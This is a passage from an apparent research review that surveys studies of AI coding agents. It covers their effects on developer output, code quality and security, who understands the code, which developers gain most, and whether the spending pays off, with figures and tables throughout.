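Chen and Stratton reach a similar result in the November version, where they simulate software output up to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These are model projections rather than forecasts, but the gap between them gives companies a strong reason to automate review.

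Most firms have only partly automated code review so far. In the November data, 79.1% had AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. The company that He and colleagues studied went further and merged nearly a third of its pull requests without human review. Woodruff worries about this because part of the delay comes from reviewers sending back faulty changes, and reported bugs didn't rise significantly at the firms in the study. A team can cut its approval times by giving reviewers smaller changes and better tests, or by letting one model approve another's work, and you couldn't tell which from the approval times alone.

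## Effects on code quality and maintenance

If companies merge more changes with less human review, worse code may be getting into their products. Steady revert rates, like those at the company with the doubling target, don't rule this out. Code can be worse in at least four ways, and some take far longer to notice than others.

| Kind of quality | Question about the tip fix | Usual measures | When a fault shows |
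|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the app charge the right tip? | Tests, bug reports, later fixes | Within minutes if a test covers it, otherwise when a user runs into it |
| Security | Could a stranger read other people's bills? | Scanning programs, expert audits | When someone finds or exploits it, possibly years later |
| Maintainability | Can another developer easily change the calculation? | Time needed for a later change, complexity scores, automatic warnings | At the next change to that code |
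| The team's understanding | Does anyone know why the app rounds tips up? | Surveys, interviews, records of who edits and reviews the code | When something breaks, or when the one person who knew leaves |

Most large studies rely on *static analysis*, in which a program reads code without running it and flags patterns that often cause trouble. A few of these patterns are bugs, but most are *code smells*, such as deeply nested conditions, which make working software harder to change. Such shortcuts save time now but create extra work later, and developers call that accumulated work *technical debt*.

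### Handing AI-assisted code to another developer

The most direct test of maintainability is to time how long someone else takes to change the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran this test in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers (*Echoes of AI*, 2025). Participants first added a feature to a small Java web application, producing 39 versions written with AI and 37 without. Then 75 other participants each added another feature, without AI, to a randomly assigned version.

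| Result of the second phase | Code begun with AI | Code begun without AI | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 90 minutes less to 38 more |
| Average CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.03 lower to 0.12 higher |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 1 point lower to 1 higher |

CodeHealth is a score that falls with each code smell, and test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. None of the differences was statistically significant. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. This is weaker evidence than the randomized trials of task time because participants mostly worked the way they preferred.

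This null result is evidence only against effects large enough for the experiment to detect. As a share of the 173-minute median, the interval for time runs from 52% less to 22% more. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that AI-assisted code doesn't take 50% longer to change, but it can't rule out 20% longer. A slowdown of that size could outweigh the time AI saves at first. For example, if a feature and each later change to it take 100 minutes by hand, and AI saves 31 minutes on the feature but adds 22 minutes to each change, two changes would more than use up the saving.

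Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. They had 75, which lowered that chance to about 57%. Their chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation was only 17%.

The study also randomized only which code the second developers received. The people who had written the AI-assisted code were mostly habitual or willing AI users, and they included more Java beginners. When the researchers adjusted for skill and AI experience, code from the most habitual AI users scored 0.10 points higher on CodeHealth after the second developer's changes, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19. The adjusted estimate for time remained too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

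CodeHealth scores can also fail to reflect how much code was added. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to an application that began with about 2,500, and still got the second-highest score of the first phase. Around 90% of the addition was comments, tests and a large library. Every file may have been tidy, but the next developer would have five times as much code to work with. That participant was unusual, since the median AI user added fewer lines than the median person working without AI. Small additions could still build up in a large project that many people extend for months, and a task lasting a few hours wouldn't reveal this. The lead researcher, Markus Borg, works at CodeScene, the company behind CodeHealth.

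### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. Using a difference-in-differences analysis, they compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file, used the same programming language and had a similar history of activity, including monthly activity in the six months before adoption.

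In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure was significantly higher than expected. But static analysis warnings rose by an average of 30% and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted.

The complexity score here measures how hard code is to follow, so it rises with branches and loops, especially nested ones. Complexity slows later work because a developer has to understand the cases before changing any of them. If a tip calculation depends on whether the diner pays in cash, whether the group splits the bill and whether the tip is a percentage, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to get right. With two more such conditions, there are 32. A developer or agent changing the rounding rule must work out which combinations the change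 affects.

He and colleagues estimated the size of this drag with a second model, which relates each month's complexity to the number of lines added in the next. In simplified form,

lines added next month, relative to what they would have been = (relative complexity)^(−0.718)

A 42% rise in complexity therefore cuts the next month's lines by about 22%, since 1.42^(−0.718) = 0.78. Doubling complexity cuts them by 39%, although the paper's text gives 64.5%. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's whole boost, so He and colleagues accept that technical debt alone probably doesn't explain why the gains vanished.

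Some developers probably stopped using Cursor. A settings file shows only that somebody tried the tool. Output stayed higher in the months when developers were still editing those files. The gain at Microsoft may have persisted partly because employees can't drop a frustrating tool as easily as volunteers can. The Microsoft engineers also had newer agents.

In the same model, most of the added debt appears to have come from having more code rather than worse code. Once He and colleagues accounted for each project's growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in similar projects without Cursor, so the code seems to have been somewhat harder to follow for its size.

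*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis with newer agents that open their own pull requests. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%, and output was still higher six months later. In 117 projects that already used an AI code editor, neither commits nor lines added changed significantly. Complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%.

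This makes it less likely that an early fade is inevitable and more likely that the rise in complexity is real. The second group is weaker evidence, though. Its complexity already exceeded that of the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused all of the increase.

### Faults that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced technical debt to individual commits, which can't be done from project totals. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits marked as involving an AI assistant, in 6,299 GitHub projects. They found that 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and counted 484,366 issues in all. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were potential security problems.

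Many of the correctness problems came from code that looked right by itself but didn't fit the code around it. In one Intel project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it, so the program crashed, and the mistake stayed in the project for more than three weeks. Undefined names like this one made up over four fifths of the correctness problems. But the 28,931 of those problems came from 1,650 commits, about 18 each, so a small number of bad commits had a large effect on the total.

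In these commits, AI also cleaned up old code, removing 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 it introduced. But it introduced more correctness and security problems than it removed. These results fit the idea that AI is better at tidying recognisable patterns than at judging how a change will affect the rest of the program.

The projects' latest versions still contained 22.7% of the issues that Liu and colleagues could trace. The share was almost the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%), so teams may tend to remove issues early or not at all. But some of the issues that disappeared may have been in branches that nobody merged and never needed fixing. About 14% of the issues in a checked sample were false alarms. The study's larger limitation is that it has no human-written commits for comparison, so we can't tell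 whether the same developers would have introduced fewer problems by hand.

### How soon people rewrite agent code

Researchers have tried to make that comparison using *churn*, the rate at which developers change or delete code after merging it. High churn has traditionally been a sign of defects. But Robbes and colleagues point out that agents make it easy to write disposable code for trying out an idea, which may be useful for a week and then deleted. Low churn is just as ambiguous, because developers also leave code alone when nobody uses it or when they are afraid to change it.

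Studies disagree on how well agent-written code survives. Popescu and colleagues checked whether newly added lines were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. They found that human-written commits stayed intact more often than those of any of the five agents they studied, though the differences were small. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) summarise that study and four others, and show that the choice of method can easily change the result. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in AIDev, a dataset introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), and analysed the same lines in 88 ways.

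Copied code is one example of the problem, because projects often include files from outside libraries, and an update replaces every line of such a file at once. In this dataset, 34% of the human-written lines were in files that people had copied or a program had generated, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. With these files included, 50% of the human lines were later changed, compared with 30% without them. This made the agents look much better for reasons unrelated to how they code.

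Code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in nearly every version of Rahman and colleagues' analysis. For Devin, a background agent, the result depended on whether they treated every line as independent evidence. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people rewrote Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did after the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, as they do when one commit deletes a whole folder. Shuffling the labels at random produced about that many apparent differences.

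The results also depend on how long researchers track the code. Within 14 days of merging, developers had changed 12.0% of Devin's lines, 9.6% of human-written lines and 8.3% of lines from supervised agents. Most of the supervised agents' advantage over human code appeared after those 14 days, so a study that stops at three weeks would miss much of it.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked agent and human code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. People changed both kinds of code at a similar rate, but agent code received corrective changes, such as bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate. The rate of corrective work, including work done by people, rose in months after agents had written a larger share of a project's code.

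That is some of the best evidence that agent code contains more mistakes, but it depends on a program correctly guessing the purpose of each change. Xia and Miller's program agreed closely with one researcher's labels on a sample of 100 commits. But when Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result changed with the method of classification. Even a small change in method can affect the result. In a test in their earlier work, letting keywords match parts of words greatly inflated one category of maintenance for agent code, because "auth" matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits.

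### Security flaws

Code can pass every test and be easy to read but still expose customers' data, so security needs separate evidence. Liu and colleagues found that 1.7% of AI commits introduced a potential security problem, and that AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many of these problems as they fixed. The most common was a file path that an outsider might manipulate to reach files in other folders.

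In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote a database query that included a table name exactly as the user typed it. An attacker who controlled that name could have inserted database commands and perhaps read private data. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer replaced it. Other warnings describe code that is safe now but would become dangerous if a later change let outsiders supply the input, so the number of warnings doesn't show how many ways there are to break in.

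Xia and Miller compared agents with people, which Liu and colleagues did not do. They scanned files before and after each commit and found that agents introduced more security weaknesses than people did, and more outside libraries with known vulnerabilities. Older studies are less consistent. Pearce and colleagues found critical vulnerabilities in about 40% of AI-generated code for security-sensitive situations, while Asare and colleagues found that AI's code was not demonstrably worse than people's. Controlled experiments on whether developers write less secure code with AI have also had mixed results, as He and colleagues note.

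Together, these findings are moderate evidence that agents added more security flaws than people did in open-source projects up to early 2026. They provide little evidence about how many of those flaws anyone could exploit, or about companies where specialists check each release.

### Who understands the code

Code scans can't detect when nobody on a team can explain its software, and the evidence on this problem is the thinnest. In their study of the company with the output target, He and colleagues cite research finding that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding of the code and their sense of ownership. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey describes the result as *cognitive debt* and *intent debt*. Roughly, a team with cognitive debt no longer knows how its code works, and one with intent debt no longer knows why the code is the way it is.

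A developer who writes a tip calculation by hand has to decide whether to round up or down, and will probably remember the decision. An agent can make that choice without the developer noticing. The code may be correct and easy to read, but when a restaurant complains about the rounding six months later, nobody knows whether it was deliberate.

An experiment with 54 people gives this idea some support. Kosmyna and colleagues found that participants who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity while writing and remembered less of their work than those who used a search engine or no tool. This finding may not apply to software, because a developer who reviews, tests and repairs an agent's code has more chances to learn it than a student who submits an essay.

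Ownership also affects defects. Research at Microsoft from before coding agents found more defects in parts of a program that many occasional contributors had changed, and agents make it much easier to be an occasional contributor. Core contributors tend to do the work of keeping such changes consistent. In open-source projects, they reviewed more and wrote less of their own code after Copilot's launch. Rahman and colleagues also found that people made most of the later changes to agent-written code, by every count they used. This work takes people time, but it also keeps them familiar with the code.

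### Testing and review habits

Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they began working with agents. All three measures of testing improved slightly, whereas we might expect developers to write fewer tests if AI made them careless. Coding effort stayed about the same, and pull request descriptions became 77% longer.

In Awan's study, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in much the same way among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. The change therefore may not be a sign of complacency.

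Review loosened in the comparison group too, so the trend wasn't specific to projects using agents, though AI may still have contributed to it. Developers in that group could have used chatbots or autocomplete without leaving a trace, or had more AI-written changes to review elsewhere. The longer descriptions are weak evidence of better understanding, since an agent can write a long description as easily as code. The improvement in testing is more encouraging, although more tests don't necessarily catch more faults.

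Looser review may do more harm where agents write much of the code. Xia and Miller found that agent code received about 6% more maintenance, relative to human code, for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's changes merged without review. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, so requiring a review might not remove the whole difference.

### Why a tidy change can still add debt

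Studies can accurately report better testing habits, a null result in an experiment and a 30% rise in warnings, because they measure different amounts of code over different periods. Suppose the bill-splitting app has 10,000 lines and 100 warnings. The team uses an agent to add 3,000 lines with the same rate of warnings, and tests them slightly better than before. The app now has 130 warnings. Anyone who compares one AI-written file with one human-written file will find no difference in warnings, as Borg and colleagues might, but anyone who scans the whole project will find 30% more, as He and colleagues did.

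Whether those extra warnings matter depends on what the 3,000 lines do. If they add a feature that thousands of diners use, the upkeep is a normal part of having more software. If they are ten dashboards that nobody opens, the team is maintaining code that brings almost no benefit, and deleting the dashboards would remove the debt.

The maintenance burden also depends on whether a person or an agent makes the next change. Borg's second group worked by hand, and complexity scores reflect what human readers find difficult. An agent might handle a complex function that a person would struggle to follow, and He et al. acknowledge that the scores may not suit AI-written code. But a team that relies on agents to maintain such code needs them to keep working well as it becomes harder for people to check.

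## Which developers and which code gain most

The evidence suggests that AI helps more with new code than with old, but studies disagree about whether beginners or experts gain more. A company deciding where to spend its AI budget needs to know how the gains are distributed, because an average gain of 25% could mean that every developer merges 25% more pull requests, or that half of them merge 50% more and the other half gain nothing.

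### Four answers about experience

Less experienced developers seemed to gain most from autocomplete. In the company trials of 2022 and 2023, Cui and colleagues could check this only at Microsoft, where they knew each developer's hiring date and grade. They split the developers into two groups by hiring date, then did the same separately by grade and by the number of pull requests completed before the trial.

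| Developers split by | Gain in pull requests, group with less | Gain in pull requests, group with more | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at Microsoft | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Seniority | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Earlier output | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

Chance could explain any of these differences. Commits and builds show the same pattern, but they come from the same people in the same weeks, so they add little independent evidence. Demirer, one of the researchers, said in Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that the team didn't see much of an effect for experienced developers. That describes the estimates fairly, but they are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gain for that group too.

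Cui and colleagues got a clearer result by comparing everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't. The offer raised junior developers' pull requests by an estimated 13% and lowered senior developers' by an estimated 8%, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. By the end of the data, 79% of juniors and 74% of seniors had taken up Copilot, which could account for part of the gap. But lower uptake would bring the seniors' figure closer to zero, not below it, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

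In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 GitHub developers between 2019 and 2024. They then compared each US developer's output in quarters with more and less AI-written code. Going from no AI-written functions to 29%, the US average at the end of 2024, was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, while early-career developers saw no significant effect. Yet the newest developers on GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

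A non-significant effect may still be real, and nobody randomly assigned these developers to use more AI. The program's mistakes also pull the estimated effects towards zero. If it makes more mistakes on beginners' code, they could explain part of the gap between beginners and seniors.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that at Microsoft in early 2026, junior engineers and the more senior managers gained more from coding agents than mid-level engineers did. Mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none. Gains were also smallest among people with a medium length of service. The percentage gains are useful mainly for comparing groups, because the researchers estimated them as if each extra day of use added the same amount, which somewhat overstates the gain at three days.

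This method is also weakest for the least and most senior staff. People in their first year at a company merge more pull requests as they learn the job, with or without an agent. The researchers excluded anyone who started using the tool within six months of joining, but they still suspect that this growth inflates the very large estimate for first-year staff. The bias from comparing coding weeks with meeting weeks is probably largest for senior managers, who may code only occasionally.

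At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the engineering grades, but a much larger jump among managers.

| Grade | Developers | Gain in pull requests after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers below senior | 163 | 27% |
| Senior | 110 | 42% |
| Staff | 55 | 39% |
| Principal | 16 | 38% |
| Management | 42 | 86% |

These gains come from the simpler of the paper's models, whose average effect was nearly twice that of the stricter one. All five estimates are therefore probably too high, though the comparison between grades may still hold. Engineers below senior level gained the least, which is weak evidence against the idea that beginners benefit most.

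### Why the answers differ

The tools changed between these studies, and in theory this could affect who gains most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) describes a model by the economists Ide and Talamàs in which autonomous AI mostly benefits the most knowledgeable workers, while AI that assists a person mostly benefits the least knowledgeable. If nothing else mattered, juniors would gain most from autocomplete and seniors most from agents.

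The autocomplete trial at Microsoft fits this prediction, but two of the other studies don't. In Daniotti and colleagues' data, which end before supervised agents began to spread, seniors were already the ones gaining. When Microsoft's engineers used agents, juniors gained more than mid-level engineers.

Differences in who adopts the tools could also distort the results. Juniors were keener on Copilot in 2022 and 2023, but in 2026 their odds of first trying Copilot CLI in a given week were 13% to 14% lower than those of mid-level engineers. Perhaps only the most enthusiastic juniors tried it, which would overstate how much juniors in general gain. However, the difference in adoption is small and unlikely to explain much. If 5% of mid-level engineers tried the tool in some week, about 4.3% of juniors would have done so.

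Low starting output is a better explanation for the managers' gains. A manager who goes from one pull request a month to 1.86 gains 86% but adds less than one pull request, while a senior engineer who goes from 20 to 28.4 gains only 42% but adds more than eight. He and colleagues suggest that AI lets managers who had written little code contribute more. That may be valuable, but it doesn't mean the company should buy agents for its managers first. Low output explains the juniors' gains less well. At Microsoft, gains differed less between developers with low and high earlier output than they did by seniority or time at the company, although all three estimates are noisy.

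The usual argument for why seniors should gain more is that checking an agent's work takes skill. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers understand AI-written code and find its mistakes faster. In a survey of attendees of a Microsoft event about agents, one developer said the tools suited seniors because they can break a job into small pieces and judge the result, while juniors "don't know what they don't know". A principal-level developer described coding tasks that needed five to ten clarifying prompts, each taking 10 to 15 minutes. The developer still found this useful because they could work on design documents, reviews and meetings while waiting. A junior with fewer of those duties has less to do in that time.

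The pull request counts neither confirm nor refute this argument, because an agent-written fix counts toward the total of the junior developer who submitted it, even if a senior colleague's skilled review made it usable.

Much of the disagreement may arise because "experience" can mean either general programming skill or familiarity with a particular codebase. General skill helps a developer direct an agent and notice its mistakes. Familiarity with the codebase reduces what an agent can add, because the developer already knows where everything is. An engineer with 20 years of experience who recently joined Microsoft counts as short-tenure in the autocomplete trial, despite having plenty of general skill.

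On this reading, skilled developers working in unfamiliar code gain most, and those who know their code very well gain least. METR's 2025 trial supports the part about familiarity, because AI slowed developers down more on tasks where they rated themselves as experts. Familiarity would also explain the pattern at Microsoft, since new engineers don't know the code yet and senior managers may have lost touch with it, while mid-level engineers work in it every day. But none of these studies measured general skill and familiarity separately for the same people, so this remains a plausible guess.

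### New code and old code

There is less evidence on the age of code, but it is more consistent. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in repositories (code projects) created since 2022 and by a non-significant 12% in older ones. The difference between the two increases is statistically significant. This matters because a significant result and a non-significant one can easily come from the same underlying effect.

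Both figures come from the simpler model, so they are probably too high. The gap between them may also be too wide. The company went from about 500 repositories to more than 1,000 between 2024 and 2026, so work was moving into new code anyway, and the model's estimates of AI's effect may include some of that shift.

The company's old and new code also differ in language. The older core, which dates from 2012, is written in Ruby, while the newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. Cui and colleagues, discussing why Copilot's effect might differ between companies, point out that AI tools tend to do better in languages that are common in their training data. But Ruby is fairly common too, so language is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

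He and colleagues consider their result consistent with METR's 2025 trial, in which tasks on mature projects took 19% longer with AI. Both results suggest that old code is harder for AI, but He and colleagues still found a 12% gain there rather than a slowdown. The company's developers also had newer tools, and an increase in monthly pull requests doesn't necessarily mean less time per task.

Old code is harder partly because of the unwritten knowledge that METR's developers described. Suppose the bill-splitting app is now 12 years old, and its tip calculation rounds down in one country because a payment company there once rejected amounts that had been rounded up. The developer who fixed the problem never wrote this down, so an agent that tidies the calculation will probably remove the exception. A colleague who remembers the incident has to explain it to the agent or catch the mistake in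 review, and either can take longer than editing the line by hand.

Old projects also tend to have stricter standards. An agent can write a working fix in two minutes and still leave half an hour of work on tests, documentation and naming before a maintainer will accept it. In a new app with looser standards, the fix would be most of the work.

The size of the codebase also matters. At roughly ten tokens a line, a new app with 10,000 lines is about 100,000 tokens, which many models can read at once. The average project in METR's trial had 1.1 million lines, or about 11 million tokens. In a project that size, an agent can miss a second copy of a calculation in a folder it never opened.

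Age itself doesn't cause these problems. A team can write down why the odd rounding rule exists, and put its conventions in a guidance file that the agent loads every time. Agents were able to convert all of Bun largely because they could run its tests to check whether they had broken something. Most of Microsoft's developers also maintain long-lived products, yet those who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests. An old project with good tests and clear documentation may therefore suit an agent better than a messy new one, though no study here has compared them directly.

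### Attempting unfamiliar work

If AI helps most where developers know least, it should also lead them to attempt work they would otherwise have avoided. Quispe and Xu looked for this effect in developers' choice of programming languages. They followed 5,346 GitHub developers for 28 months and dated each one's adoption of Claude Code by the first commit that named Claude as co-author. They compared developers who had already adopted it with those who would adopt it later.

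Before adoption, developers worked in an average of 0.9 languages a month. In the month of adoption, they worked in 2.5 more languages than expected. About 1.2 of the languages were new to them in the data. The increase fell to 1.2 the next month and 0.7 the month after, then faded towards zero.

The increase of 2.5 languages overstates the change, because the baseline of 0.9 includes months in which a developer wrote no code. In months when they used at least one language, the same developers had averaged 2.9. By this definition, a developer can adopt Claude Code only in a month with a commit, so it is fairer to compare the 2.9 languages of an ordinary active month with the roughly 3.4 (0.9 + 2.5) of the adoption month. That is an increase of about half a language.

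Quispe and Xu checked whether they were just counting the agent's own work. When they removed every commit that named Claude as co-author, the increase in the adoption month was still 1.7 languages, about two thirds of the original. But some AI-written code has no such label, and this check doesn't address the problem of inactive months. Developers also made about 35 more commits than expected in the adoption month, and Quispe and Xu found that the lasting part of the increase in languages came from doing more work rather than using more languages in each commit.

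Developers who had previously worked in few languages started using two to three times as many new languages as equally active developers who had worked in many. Quispe and Xu predicted this, reasoning that specialists have the most unfamiliar languages left to try. The result is partly true by definition, since almost any language is new to someone who has used only one.

The largest uncertainty is whether developers adopt an agent before or after deciding to start a project. A Python developer may install Claude Code because they have already decided to write an app in Rust. The researchers acknowledge this and call their results associations. Even if the decision came first, the agent may still have helped, because the developer might have abandoned the project without it.

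Other evidence supports this. Daniotti and colleagues found that developers using AI at the average US rate tried 2.7% more new combinations of software libraries, again mainly because of senior developers. In the Microsoft survey, one engineer described splitting a huge test project into five files, a change they would never have taken on before. Quispe and Xu caution that this evidence concerns what developers can produce, so a Python developer who delivers a Rust app with an agent may not have learned any Rust.

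### What beginners learn

Producing code without learning from it matters most for beginners, who still need to learn enough to check an agent's work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomized trial for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Half the developers completed coding tasks in Trio with an AI assistant, and the other half did so without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

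Developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 4 to 30 points. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a developer needs when an agent's code doesn't work. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, so on average they understood somewhat less and saved little or no time.

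Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole job scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas or answer questions about its code did about as well as people without AI. Each group had only a few people, and participants chose their own approach, so more curious or capable developers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

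The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the gap lasts. In a real job, a beginner who works faster also gets more practice. As a crude illustration, a beginner who learns a quarter less from each task (50 ÷ 67 = 0.75) but completes 40% more tasks learns about the same amount in total (0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05). This calculation overestimates learning if the extra tasks repeat the same lesson. It may also overestimate learning with agents, because the trial used a chat assistant, and an agent leaves even less for the learner to do.

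For a beginner, a rise in the number of pull requests is a poor sign of progress. A new developer on the bill-splitting team could find the cause of the double tip by hand before asking an agent for the fix, or ask why the fix works before merging it. Both take longer than accepting the agent's change, so a team that judges its juniors by the number of pull requests discourages both.

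## Whether coding is among the most valuable uses of AI

The claim that coding agents are one of the most valuable uses of AI goes further than any study of developers can. A company could merge twice as many pull requests and still lose money on them, and even a profitable use of AI might be worth less than a dozen others. The claim depends on four premises:

1. People use coding agents, and pay for them, on a large scale.
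2. The agents raise useful output, not just the amount of code.
3. The gain is worth more than its full cost, including the time people spend on supervision and review.
4. Most other uses of AI yield less.

The last item on the list includes the word "most" because a use can be among the most valuable without being the single most valuable. The evidence gets thinner towards the end.

### Use and revenue

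Surveys and GitHub traces leave little doubt that a large share of developers use agents, many of them every day. What customers pay is best documented for Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts when it filed to go public in October 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter alone.

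Anthropic's run rate had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it is a projection rather than money received. Anthropic cautions in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), put growth from the second quarter to the third at 45% and considered that disappointing, though revenue would more than quadruple in a year at that pace.

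These totals include everything people do with Claude, from legal research to homework. The figures for coding's share are older, and they differ widely because they describe different products. In February 2026 Anthropic put Claude Code's annual revenue run rate at over $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company. The September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, found that coding made up 36% of use in the Claude app. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of use. But *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4.2% of messages to ChatGPT were about programming.

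| What the share refers to | Period | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, Claude Code only | February 2026 | About 18% |
| Use of the Claude app | 2025 | 36% |
| Businesses' direct use of Claude's models (includes mathematics) | 2025 | 44% |
| Messages to ChatGPT on personal accounts | 2024–2025 | 4.2% |

The 18% is too low an estimate of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue, because developers also use Claude through products such as Cursor and Copilot. The ChatGPT figure leaves out business accounts, where coding is probably more common. Even so, most chatbot users aren't programming.

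Developers do seem to spend far more each. Rijo reports that people who use Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding average less than $75 a month. At the company with the doubling target, Claude Code cost $856 per developer, more than eleven times as much. That company didn't limit spending on AI, so the typical difference is probably smaller, but the difference helps explain how a minority of users can account for so much of the revenue. Coding's lead may not last. Anthropic says that adoption of Cowork, its agent for office work, has outpaced Claude Code's at the same age. But Cowork launched to a much larger customer base.

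### Why spending is only partial evidence of value

A company that buys a coding agent expects it to be worth at least its price. If buyers judge correctly, the value they receive is at least equal to the revenue, and probably higher, since some would have paid more. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI is more likely to be priced below its value than above it, because open-source models provide fierce competition.

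Buyers may misjudge how useful AI coding tools are. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and most of them kept using Cursor afterwards. At a large company, the engineers who use a tool don't pay for it, and the manager who approves the budget may never use it. If managers also set targets for AI use, some of the spending reflects people meeting those targets rather than how useful the tool is.

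Repeat purchases are better evidence of value than first purchases because the buyer has had a chance to learn how useful the product is, but customers also stay or leave for other reasons. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that in spring 2026 Microsoft told most of its engineers that it would end their Claude Code licences in about a month and that they should move to Copilot CLI. Copilot is Microsoft's own product, so the decision is weak evidence of which tool helped engineers more.

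Adding up the revenue of several AI companies also counts some money twice. If a developer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of it for access to Claude, the two companies together report $160 in revenue, but the developer has spent only $100.

Investment is an even less direct measure of realized value. Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, about eleven times its run rate. Nearly all of this is for computing capacity, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030. These commitments reflect the demand Anthropic expects, which extends well beyond coding.

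### Whether the extra output is useful

Most of the studies of newer tools support the premise that agents raise output, though finished issues and releases rise by much less than pull requests.

How useful the extra work is remains mostly a matter of opinion. The median technical worker in METR's survey said the value of their work had risen by at least 40%. A gain that large would easily justify the cost of the tools, but METR doubts that the real gains are so large. It's safer to start from the cost and ask how large a gain would cover it.

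### The break-even point

Assume that a developer costs a company $15,000 a month in pay, benefits and overheads, and that a month of the developer's ordinary work is worth exactly that much. Tools that cost $856 a month then pay for themselves if they raise the value of delivered work by

856 ÷ 15,000 = 5.7%

That is a low bar, about an extra day of work each month. But the best-measured gains are in pull requests, and only part of such a gain reaches users. Reviewing the extra changes also takes time, which at 160 hours a month costs about $94 an hour. If *p* is the pass-through from pull requests to delivered value and *h* is the number of extra review hours per developer each month, the break-even point becomes

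required rise in pull requests = (856 + 94*h*) ÷ (15,000*p*)

The table shows the result for three values of *p*. The first assumes that the whole gain reaches users. The second is the share of the gain in pull requests that became resolved issues at the companies Chen and Stratton studied. The third is roughly the ratio of the gain in releases to the gain in commits on GitHub, used here to represent a case where very little of the gain reaches users.

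| Extra review per developer | Monthly cost | Rise needed if *p* = 100% | If *p* = 38% | If *p* = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $856 | 5.7% | 15% | 34% |
| 4 hours | $1,232 | 8.2% | 22% | 49% |
| 8 hours | $1,608 | 10.7% | 28% | 64% |

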